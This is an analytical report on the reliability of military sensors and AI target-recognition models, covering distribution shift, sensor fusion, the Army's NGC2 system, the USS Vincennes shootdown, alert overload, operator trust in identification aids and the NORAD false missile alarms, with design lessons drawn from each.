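The guarantee assumes that new pictures come from the same source and have the same mix as the test images, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) tested this assumption on a set of medical images. The lists met their stated rate for familiar images but fell short on images from a different source, and also when only the mix of labels changed. Medical images differ greatly from battlefield images, but the guarantee depends on the same assumption for both.

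*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) adjusted the limit for new conditions without labels for the new images. In tests on handwritten digits and small everyday pictures, this recovered part of the lost reliability but made the lists longer. A list such as "tank, truck, bus or artillery" may well include the right answer but gives the commander little to act on.

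### A different kind of sensor and deliberate deception

Visible-light and thermal cameras tend to fail for different reasons. A visible-light camera doesn't work in the dark, while hot pavement can hide a warm engine from a thermal camera. If a separate model processes each camera's images, a disagreement between the models is a useful warning that one of them may be wrong.

Many systems merge the images first, which can hide the loss of one camera, just as merging radar reports can hide the loss of a radar. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested this with a model that combines visible and thermal images to find drones. The researchers blurred and dimmed the visible image in one test and blurred the thermal image in another. Performance changed only a little in either case. Designers want that stability, but it means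 the system needs to check each image before merging them.

Two models can also share a weakness if they were trained on the same objects. Suppose each mistakes 5% of wrecked vehicles for working tanks. If their errors are independent, both will make this mistake on 0.25% of wrecks. But if both were trained on the same few mislabeled wrecks, they may both make it on nearly 5%, and the second sensor would then catch almost none of the first one's errors.

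An enemy trying to deceive a sensor makes all these statistics less reliable, because the error rates were measured on pictures that nobody designed to mislead the model. A good decoy may produce a sharp, familiar image that the model classifies with high confidence, so it can pass the image-quality check, the detector of unfamiliar inputs and the calibrated score. A different kind of sensor helps more, because the decoy then has to imitate the real object in two ways at once. Information from outside the picture, such as whether the object has moved since yesterday or left tracks, also helps more.

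### Approved operating conditions

The simplest protection is to list the conditions in which the model has been tested, and to give a warning or restrict its use outside them. The system can check some of these conditions automatically. In the radar experiment, for example, the steeper view was from about 30° above the horizontal, while the other radar images were from about 17° or less. An aircraft measures its own height and the direction of its radar, so its software could have calculated the angle without using the model's output and reported that it was outside the tested range.

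The list of conditions can become long. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes what a radar recognition system has to cope with, including new viewing conditions, different frequency bands, changes in a target's pose or shape, partly hidden targets, and jamming. For example, four weather conditions, four viewing angles, four types of terrain and four states of the target make 256 combinations. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 independent images, its true error rate is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would do that well only about 5% of the time. Showing this for every combination would take 76,800 labelled images. Testers normally have far fewer, so some conditions are approved on the assumption that results from similar ones carry over.

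That assumption has often proved wrong. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a robotics professor and former Navy pilot used a school bus and a fire engine in odd positions to show how vision software could fail on ordinary vehicles. The same expert pointed out that such positions are normal on a battlefield. Vision models have improved a great deal since then, but testers still have to check whether a particular model recognises a tank on its side.

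Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, propose a database that would record each function's intended uses, its known risks and the limitations operators need to know about. Developers would update the record if the intended use changed. The database would help only with conditions that people can name in advance, so it would not help with an unforeseen type of camouflage.

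### What explanations can verify

Some tools try to show why a model gave an answer. One common method covers part of the picture and measures how much the model's confidence falls. Suppose a model is 92% confident that a vehicle is a tank. If covering the vehicle lowers its confidence to 90%, but covering the trees in the background lowers it to 35%, the model is relying on the trees. Perhaps all the tanks in its training pictures stood at the edge of the same wood. Engineers who find this before the system enters service can correct the training data.

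Even if the confidence depends mostly on the vehicle, the label may be wrong, because a truck that looks like a tank would produce the same result. The explanation also cannot show that the camera is pointing where the display indicates, that the picture is recent, or that the vehicle belongs to the enemy.

The explanation method also needs testing. Engineers can replace the model's weights with random numbers and run the method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it was showing the outlines in the picture and not what the model had learned. Written explanations from a language model need particular caution, because a fluent account of why an object is a tank may not match the calculation that produced the label. Explanations are more useful to engineers looking for flaws than to a commander with 26 seconds to decide.

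### The US Army's new command system

The US Army is putting trained models into Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which will replace its existing command systems. NGC2 gathers more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers into one display built around Lattice, a program from the defence company Anduril, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

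ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025) describes a November 2025 test in Colorado in which the 4th Infantry Division used machine learning to find targets for artillery. A small drone sent video to models that looked for T-72 tanks. When a model identified one, another application marked it as hostile and sent the result to the soldiers directing the guns.

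Identifying a tank as a T-72 does not show that it is hostile, since both Russia and Ukraine use that tank. Calling it hostile requires separate evidence, except on a firing range, where every tank is a target.

U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025) records a press briefing at which the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said that his soldiers had spent a week teaching the models to recognise "hulks", the old vehicles they shoot at on the range, as tanks. This was correct for the exercise, but in a war a model trained this way might well nominate a burnt-out hulk as a target, and firing at it would waste shells.

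Ellis acknowledged that the test involved only one target, in a place the soldiers roughly knew, and that he had no measurement of how much time the model saved. The system left some cases for a person to decide, and a person also checked the high-confidence ones before anyone fired. The exercise could show that a detection travels from the drone to the guns, but one target is too few to measure how often the models miss a tank or report one that is not there.

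Joseph Welch, the official in charge of the programme, told the same briefing that soldiers could quickly reject false targets because they were "not searching everywhere". Searching fewer places saves time but makes them less likely to find a tank the model has missed. Welch also described soldiers' responses to the recommendations as a form of training for the models. A hurried soldier who accepts a wrong label could teach the model to repeat it, so engineers should confirm what the objects were before using the responses for training.

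Heininger (2025) reported in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* that the Army wanted soldiers and developers to be able to adjust models in the field. Striveworks, which supplied the models' software, claims in a press release that operators can detect when a model's performance is slipping and retrain it in minutes, but it gives no error rates to support this (Striveworks, 2026). Even if retraining takes minutes, testing the new version takes longer, because somebody has to collect and label fresh images.

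### A security warning and the Army's response

The best-known criticism of NGC2 concerns security. On 5 September 2025, an Army technology official, Gabriele Chiulli, warned in an internal memo that the prototype should be treated as "very high risk". Reuters saw the memo, and BNN Bloomberg published the Reuters report as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open all the applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did. Some applications had not had an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 weaknesses that still needed review.

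These reported findings don't address whether a camera works or whether a model can recognise a tank. Security alone doesn't determine whether a label is correct, but an intruder could cause errors by changing a track or replacing a model. Without a log, investigators would struggle to tell such an attack from an ordinary mistake by the model.

Anduril replied that the memo was out of date and that it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, another supplier, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's superior, the Army's chief information officer, called the memo part of a process for finding and reducing weaknesses.

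By the summer of 2026, every application had to pass code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it entered the system, officials told Axios. During one test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it. Isolating an application limits the damage from an attack, but it can remove a source of information during a battle.

The Army then tried NGC2 with about 10,000 soldiers in the California desert in July. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that equipment overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed. Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Some kept maps on whiteboards as a backup, mainly because they were still learning to use their tablets.

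On 29 July the Army declared the system ready for wider use. Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" in U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). That announcement emphasises faster decisions and gives no error rates for the recognition models. On 30 September the Army awarded Anduril a contract to extend the software to I Corps, which commands forces across the Indo-Pacific. The contract starts at $162.8 million and could reach $1.8 billion over five years, according to Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026).

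The move takes the system from a desert to jungles, islands and coasts, so the recognition models will need new tests there. When a company offers the Army a new sensor, officials now ask first whether it can connect to NGC2, according to the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6*. Once connected, the sensor shares its reports, including any wrong labels, with everyone on the network, so the reports need to include the conditions in which its model was accurate.

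Another Army team is training target-recognition models for drones on pictures from a range of environments, including pictures of hidden and camouflaged targets. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the team plans a live flight test in Arizona. This test will be much more informative than the test with the hulks if it includes wrecks, decoys and civilian vehicles, and if the testers count the targets that the models miss.

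## What operators are shown and how they respond

The people using a command system can be wrong about an aircraft even when the system's data is accurate. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's radar had tracked the airliner accurately as it climbed, and the computer had recorded its civilian IFF code, but the officers who decided to fire believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

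### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off at 06:47 GMT from an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which held the radar tracks, the IFF replies and most of the operators' button presses. The tapes did not cover the consoles of the captain and his two senior advisers.

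| Time (GMT) | What the sensors recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles (87 km) away at 900 feet, with a Mode 3 reply | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, still only Mode 3 | Reported a military IFF code and an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | Told headquarters that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
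| 06:52 | 20 miles away at about 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles away at 11,000 feet | Began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles away at 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

The F-14 label probably came from an IFF panel that was showing replies from the wrong place. The ship's identification supervisor could send IFF questions by hand, and the panel showed replies only from a range he had set, called the range gate. He selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas. The track's symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed near the airport for almost 90 seconds. In that time, the panel displayed a Mode 2 reply, which only military aircraft send, with a code that intelligence reports linked to Iranian F-14s.

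The inquiry thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Layers of air that day were bending radio waves over the horizon, an effect called ducting, so a signal from the airfield could have reached the ship. Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the reply. The ship's main computer automatically interrogated nearby tracks every minute in several modes, including Mode 2, and never received a Mode 2 reply from the airliner. The computer attached each IFF reply to a track, but an operator using the hand-operated panel had to assume which aircraft had replied.

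### The descent that did not happen

The gap between the tapes and the crew's memories was widest for altitude:

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Altitude an operator remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

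The same man gave the first and last of these remembered figures. One was too high and the other too low, so he remembered a descent of 4,200 feet when the airliner had climbed 4,550. It passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell. The inquiry concluded that at least one operator had remembered this altitude as one from before the hit.

That cannot explain the reports of a descent that the captain heard before he fired. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who was calling out the aircraft's range and altitude on the internal voice circuit whenever he found a gap. The inquiry suggested that he might have given only the range, which was falling, and listeners took it for altitude, or that he might have mistaken one number for the other himself. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously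 fits new information to what he already expects. Three other people supported his reports, but investigators could not tell whether those three had read the altitude themselves or had heard him say it.

The airliner's correct altitude was available throughout. Radio warnings to the airliner at 20 miles gave it accurately, so whoever prepared them had the right figure. The captain's air-defence adviser also had an altitude readout on his console. He did not check it, and later said of the people reporting to him, "I had no reason to doubt them."

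A change of track number could also have confused the crew. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The frigate USS Sides was reporting the same aircraft over the data link as 4131, and when the Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks, it switched to 4131. About three minutes later the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474, which was now free, for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who then called up 4474 would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, and one operator did call it up for five seconds.

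That distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, though the tapes never showed it above about 385 before it was hit. The match could be a coincidence. The inquiry found no track crossover on the data link, because the two aircraft never had the same track number at the same time. But that finding is about the computers, and a person can still look up a track number that was correct three minutes earlier.

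The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was approaching from a military airfield during a battle and ignoring radio warnings. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, wrote that the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty himself thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

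Crist's view fits the captain's behaviour better. The captain had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited, because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He was evidently still undecided, and he turned the key within about half a minute of the first report of a descent. A report of a climb would have given him one more reason to wait, although Crowe is right that a climbing aircraft could still have been hostile.

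The false picture persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the plane was diving, flying at more than 500 mph and outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry contradicted him on all three points.

### Showing a trend

The Vincennes had four large screens, each 42 inches square, for the captain and his senior officers. The screens showed each track's position, course and speed on a map, but they could not show its current altitude, which appeared only as a number among the track's other data on the smaller readouts of individual consoles. A single reading, such as "11,000", does not show whether an aircraft is climbing, so the operator has to remember an earlier reading and be sure that it belonged to the same track.

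A computer can calculate the trend from two altitudes, h₁ and h₂, measured at times t₁ and t₂:

rate of climb = (h₂ − h₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The airliner climbed from 7,000 to 11,230 feet as it went from 29 to 16 miles from the ship. At around 365 knots, it covered those 13 miles in a little over two minutes, so it was climbing at about 2,000 feet a minute. The coordinator's reports implied a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, or roughly 6,000 feet a minute at that speed. An upward arrow beside the aircraft's symbol would have shown everyone that it was climbing, not descending as he reported.

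The software must not calculate the trend over too short a time. If each altitude reading has an expected error of 100 feet, two readings 4 seconds apart give a rate with an expected error of √2 × 100 ÷ 4 = 35 feet a second, or about 2,100 feet a minute, which is enough to make a level aircraft appear to dive. Taking the readings 30 seconds apart reduces the error to under 300 feet a minute, but the display then takes longer to show a real dive. A small graph of the last two minutes reduces this problem because the operator can see both the long climb and any recent change.

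After the shootdown, Crowe and the Defense Secretary, Frank Carlucci, visited a mock-up of the ship's command centre. Crowe then recommended putting vital data on the large screens so commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays. He also recommended considering a simple "ascending" or "descending" label. Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Fogarty also asked the Navy to find a way to make the range gate follow the selected track.

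### "No reply", "not asked" and "equipment down"

The IFF error calls for more than an arrow, because the operator needed to know where the panel had been listening. Many displays reduce several different situations to the word "unknown". A clearer display would separate them:

| Label beside the track | What has happened | What it shows about identity |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reply, 3 seconds ago | The interrogator received a valid code from this track's position | Strong evidence of a friend, if the mode is encrypted |
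| No reply, asked 3 seconds ago | A checked interrogator asked this aircraft and heard nothing | Some evidence against a friend, depending on how often friends fail to reply |
| Not asked | Nobody has sent a question in this mode | Nothing |
| Equipment down | The interrogator has failed or lacks valid codes | Nothing |
| Reply not matched | An aircraft answered, but from a different range or direction | Nothing about this track until somebody matches the reply |

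On the Vincennes, the military code belonged in the last row. If the panel had shown "reply from near Bandar Abbas" beside the airliner's actual range, the supervisor would have had a reason to query the aircraft again before announcing an F-14.

The label has to appear on every track the fault affects. A technician may see a red light on a maintenance screen when the officer looking at an unknown aircraft does not, and a new watch can miss it too, as on USS Gettysburg, where the operators wrongly believed IFF was working. A failed interrogator affects the whole picture, so its warning should also stay on the main display. A loss of radar coverage in one direction affects only part of the map, and shading that part would show operators where a lack of contacts doesn't mean the area is clear.

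The display should make old data look old, for example by fading a symbol once its last report is too old given the object's speed. When a track number changes, the display should show the old number beside the new one for a minute or two, and the network should avoid reusing the old number during that time.

### How many alerts a person can handle

Adding all of these warnings could overwhelm the operators they are meant to help. The Vincennes had automatic alerts for approaching aircraft, but according to the tapes, none went off during the engagement. The operators were interrupted by people and consoles instead. The internal voice circuit was so busy that operators struggled to pass information, and its sound quality became so poor that they switched to another circuit. During the gun battle, one of the ship's guns jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment to the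 floor.

An on-screen message did not necessarily help an operator see what he was doing wrong. In the last minute or so, the officer coordinating air defence pressed "engage" or "assign" five times, and each time his console displayed an instruction to select a weapon. Another operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar before the coordinator completed the steps to authorise it. The coordinator found the correct button 3 seconds after the captain had turned the firing key.

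A simple calculation shows how quickly alerts can pile up. Suppose that they arrive at random, that each takes 10 seconds to read and deal with, and that one operator takes them in order. With λ for the number arriving each second and s for the seconds each one takes,

average wait = λs² / (2(1 − λs))

| Alerts per minute | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before reading a new alert |
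|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 2.5 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 25 seconds |
| 5.5 | 92% | 55 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The wait more than doubles when alerts increase from four a minute to five. The commander in the earlier missile example had 26 seconds to decide, so at five alerts a minute, a warning about the radar would arrive, on average, just before time ran out.

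Designers can reduce the wait without hiding faults. If a failed interrogator affects 30 tracks, the system should give one alert and mark all 30 symbols instead of giving 30 alerts. It can also move a warning to the front of the queue if it concerns a track that the ship is preparing to engage. If alerts arrive at five a minute and one in ten is of this kind, the average wait for these warnings drops from 25 seconds to about 4.5.

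False alerts are harmful even when the operator has time to deal with them. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while an alert warned them of conflicts with other aircraft. As more of the alerts became false, the pilots followed them less and did better at the flying task. Ignoring unreliable alerts was a sensible use of their attention, but it would make them slower to respond to a real conflict.

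### Does it help to know how reliable an aid is?

A combat identification aid is a weapon-mounted version of IFF (identification friend or foe) for soldiers. If the target does not reply, the aid shows "unknown", and the soldier has to combine that with what he can see.

How much evidence he should demand depends on the aid. If q is the probability that an "unknown" target is hostile, and a mistaken shot at a friend is c times as bad as letting an enemy go, he should fire only if the other evidence is at least k times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend:

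k = c(1 − q) / q

Suppose c is 4. If 80% of unknown targets are enemies, k is 1, so evidence that slightly favours an enemy is enough. If only 50% are enemies, k is 4. A soldier who doesn't know that the aid has deteriorated will keep firing on evidence that is four times too weak.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether people make this adjustment. They gave 24 participants a simulated identification task with an aid whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. The informed group adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately as the reliability changed. Participants who trusted the aid's answers more also relied on it more, but their belief about its reliability did not by itself predict how much they relied on it, so a person can know how reliable an aid is and still fail to act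 on that knowledge.

Without such information, people may follow a poor aid too readily. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, 91 students searched 200 slides of terrain for a camouflaged soldier, some with an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Relying on the aid too much was more common than relying on it too little at every level of reliability. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets with an aid that was right either always or 60% of the time, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability significantly affected the soldiers' performance.

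An average reliability figure can hide a fault that appears only in certain conditions. An aid that is right 90% of the time could be wrong at random, or wrong every time two aircraft fly close together. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008), in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, studied the second kind of error, which is systematic. Their 60 command teams each consisted of one person and two software agents that recommended responses to threats. Knowing about the agents' reliability significantly affected the team's results and how often the person corrected bad recommendations. Experienced operators accepted fewer bad recommendations than inexperienced ones. For a commander, "IFF unreliable for aircraft flying in pairs" is therefore likely to be more useful than "IFF 90% reliable".

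### Information that changes during the task

Reliability can also change from minute to minute. In one experiment, two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and advised them how to respond. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other also saw a display of the aid's current confidence and how it had changed. The second group had fewer ice-related stalls and was more likely to reverse an initial response that was not working.

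The benefit depends on whether the display is accurate. Spain (2009) asked 115 people to find hidden military targets in simulated radar images. A computer aid gave advice with a confidence rating of 75%, 50% or 25%, and the experimenter described the aid to some participants as an expert and to others as a novice. Both the rating and the description affected how much participants trusted the aid and followed its advice. A display that overstates a sensor's condition, or shows a badly calibrated model's confidence, could therefore do more harm than one that omits this information.

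These results are mixed. Information about reliability helped in the identification task and the icing simulator, but it works by changing people's behaviour, so a wrong figure will mislead them as much as a right one helps. It also competes for attention with everything else on the screen. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that operators need to readjust their trust whenever a system's performance fluctuates or it conflicts with another source. That describes the problem on a ship well, but a crew with half a minute to act can readjust only if the display draws attention to the change.

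One compromise is for the display to show little when conditions are normal and give details when something changes or an operator selects a track for engagement. This gives the operator less to read. But the display will also show little if the monitoring has failed, so the monitoring needs its own heartbeat, a regular signal that shows it is still running.

### The Navy's trials after the Vincennes

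The US Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) in response to the Vincennes case and the earlier Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, as McCarthy, Johnston and Paris recount. The researchers first tested experienced officers with existing equipment, in scenarios set close to shore where warships shared the area with civilian traffic. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that existing systems served these officers poorly and that the officers sometimes lost track of the situation.

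The team then built a prototype, described in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, 1996). They based its design on how people make tactical decisions, the known limits on how people handle information, and extensive advice from people who had done the job. One part of the display plotted the history of a track's range and altitude. Another listed the evidence for and against the track being a threat, and the assumptions needed to believe either. On the Vincennes, the first would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily, and the second would have put the lack of radar signals and the aircraft's position in a civilian air corridor next to the report of an F-14.

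Morrison and colleagues had eight experienced Navy teams use the prototype alongside their usual system and compared the results with those from the usual system alone. With the prototype, the teams made significantly fewer calls to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The drop in calls is especially relevant to the Vincennes, where people were competing for space on a voice circuit that the captain depended on.

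This trial is stronger evidence for a combat centre than any of the experiments with students, because the participants were naval officers who worked in teams on several contacts at once. But it tested the whole prototype, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the altitude history, the list of evidence or some other part. It also did not specifically test faulty sensors, and a well-designed plot of false radar data would still look convincing.

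Eight teams are also too few to measure how often a rare mistake happens. Even if all eight had faced an airliner that looked like a threat and none had fired at it, the true chance of a mistaken shot could still be as high as 31%. At that rate, each team would hold fire 69% of the time, and all eight would do so about 5% of the time (0.69⁸).

Most laboratory tasks may make reliability information look more useful than it is in a combat centre. An aid that is right 60% of the time makes an error every two or three trials, so participants soon learn to doubt it. A ship's IFF may work for weeks before it fails, and by then the crew are used to trusting it. Laboratory participants are also usually rested, working alone on one task, and in no danger. A more realistic test would have a full watch team work for several hours with working sensors, then introduce one silent fault shortly before a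 friendly aircraft appeared. It would measure how long the team took to notice the fault and whether they fired.

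## Checking sensors in the time available

Because a crew may have only 26 seconds to decide whether to fire, most checks have to happen before a possible target appears. Whether another check is worthwhile in the last seconds depends on how recent the earlier ones are and what harm the delay could cause.

### Which checks fit where

Checks take anywhere from a few seconds to several hours, which largely determines when a crew can make them:

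| When | Check | Time available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the watch | Full built-in test, alignment on a surveyed mark, IFF codes in every mode | Minutes to hours | Faults that start later |
| At handover | List of known faults and temporary settings, one live IFF test | A few minutes | Faults nobody has noticed |
| Continuously | Heartbeats, comparison with known aircraft, age of data | Runs in the background | Faults that the sensor and its monitor share |
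| In the last seconds | Health label, one repeated query or one call to another unit | 5 to 20 seconds | Anything that needs diagnosis |

A check loses value as it ages. If an interrogator develops a silent fault about once in every 200 hours of use, the chance that it has one t hours after passing a perfect check is

P(fault) = 1 − e^(−t/200)

This gives 0.5% after one hour, 6% after twelve hours and 30% after three days.

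When the watch changes, knowledge of a fault can leave with the people who found it, as happened on USS Gettysburg. The outgoing crew need to pass on anything that has stopped working, intermittent faults, blanked sectors, modes without codes and the time each sensor last passed a check. If the system keeps each item on the display until somebody records a repair, the new crew do not depend on a tired colleague's memory. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater describe a related practice in the American missile-warning system. Command posts held a routine conference when somebody moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd readings.

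Periodic tests on friendly aircraft catch IFF faults that start during the watch. Suppose that every hour a crew interrogates five aircraft it knows are friendly, and treats the IFF as degraded if two or more fail to reply. In the earlier example, 5% of friends failed to reply when the IFF was healthy and 60% when it was degraded. If the failures are independent, this test detects a degraded IFF 91% of the time and wrongly classes a healthy one as degraded 2% of the time. The five aircraft should come from different units, since aircraft from one squadron may all carry the same wrong codes.

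An officer who doubts a track can also check directly with the sensor site, by calling the radar's operators or looking at a feed that bypasses the command system. This exposes errors in the computers and links between the radar and the display. But if the radar itself shows a false track, its operators will confirm it, so the officer needs to check a different kind of sensor. Officers used both methods when American screens falsely showed Soviet missile attacks in 1979 and 1980.

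### Exercise data on live screens

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, processed warning data in computers under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and radars detected the missile itself minutes later. A natural event that caused a false alarm from the satellites was unlikely to cause one from the radars as well.

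All four command posts also received data directly from the satellites and from Pave Paws, a radar that watched for missiles from submarines. Officers at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's conclusion with data from some of the sensors. Data from the other radars reached them only through NORAD.

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a mass Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system and appeared on screens at the command posts. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had used the direct feeds to find inconsistencies with a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars had detected none and the satellites had detected no launches. Brown added that the satellites and radars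 were working normally. Without that knowledge, the lack of detections would have been much weaker evidence against an attack.

According to Brown, the officers judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment, perhaps because it counts from a different moment. By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. The Department of State (1979) told allies that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and that commanders recalled them within minutes.

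NORAD had been testing software on its operational computers. It had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had not reproduced the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had already told Carter that new restrictions on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. NORAD later built a separate test facility for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

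### A faulty chip in June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. In less than two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles as well. Most of these times and numbers come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter.

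Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was false. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers had three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. A commander who knows nothing about radar can make the last check by telephoning another command post.

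It still took 32 minutes to end the alert conference. The Pentagon's duty officer had moved to a more senior conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under the standing procedures, this step also prepared the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off. The senators asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that arrived while they were searching for the source of the false data. A quick check can show that a warning is false long before anyone knows what caused it, and the crew have to keep watching for a real attack in the meantime.

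The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's test messages. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check its communication lines, using the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos, so the test messages looked like attack warnings. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong because their own screens received data by another route, and they had no display of what they were sending to everyone else.

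After the first incident, engineers installed a software fix that was supposed to stop the false messages. NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June false attacks appeared again despite the fix, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. This alert lasted 17 minutes, about half as long as the first.

According to the National Security Archive, Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, so nobody fully confirmed which part had failed in June 1980. Nobody reproduced the exact failure of November 1979 either. The officers' checks still worked, because they could compare a warning with the sensors without understanding the fault.

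### Changes to the warning system

NORAD changed the line-test messages so they no longer looked like attack warnings, and set an alarm to sound in its command post whenever a real warning went out. It added a display of outgoing messages and software that compared each message with the data it came from. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, a number the sender calculates from a message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch means a digit has changed on the way.

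The command posts kept voice circuits open continuously so that they could compare displays at once. NORAD also switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. This avoided the faulty equipment, but the backup lacked some of the displays that NORAD used to assess an attack in detail.

SAC's orders changed too. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first. A NORAD paper, Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, gives a stricter version of the rule, in which SAC would not change its posture until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in the warning or direct satellite data arrived. Pave Paws data seems to have been an alternative when satellite data was unavailable.

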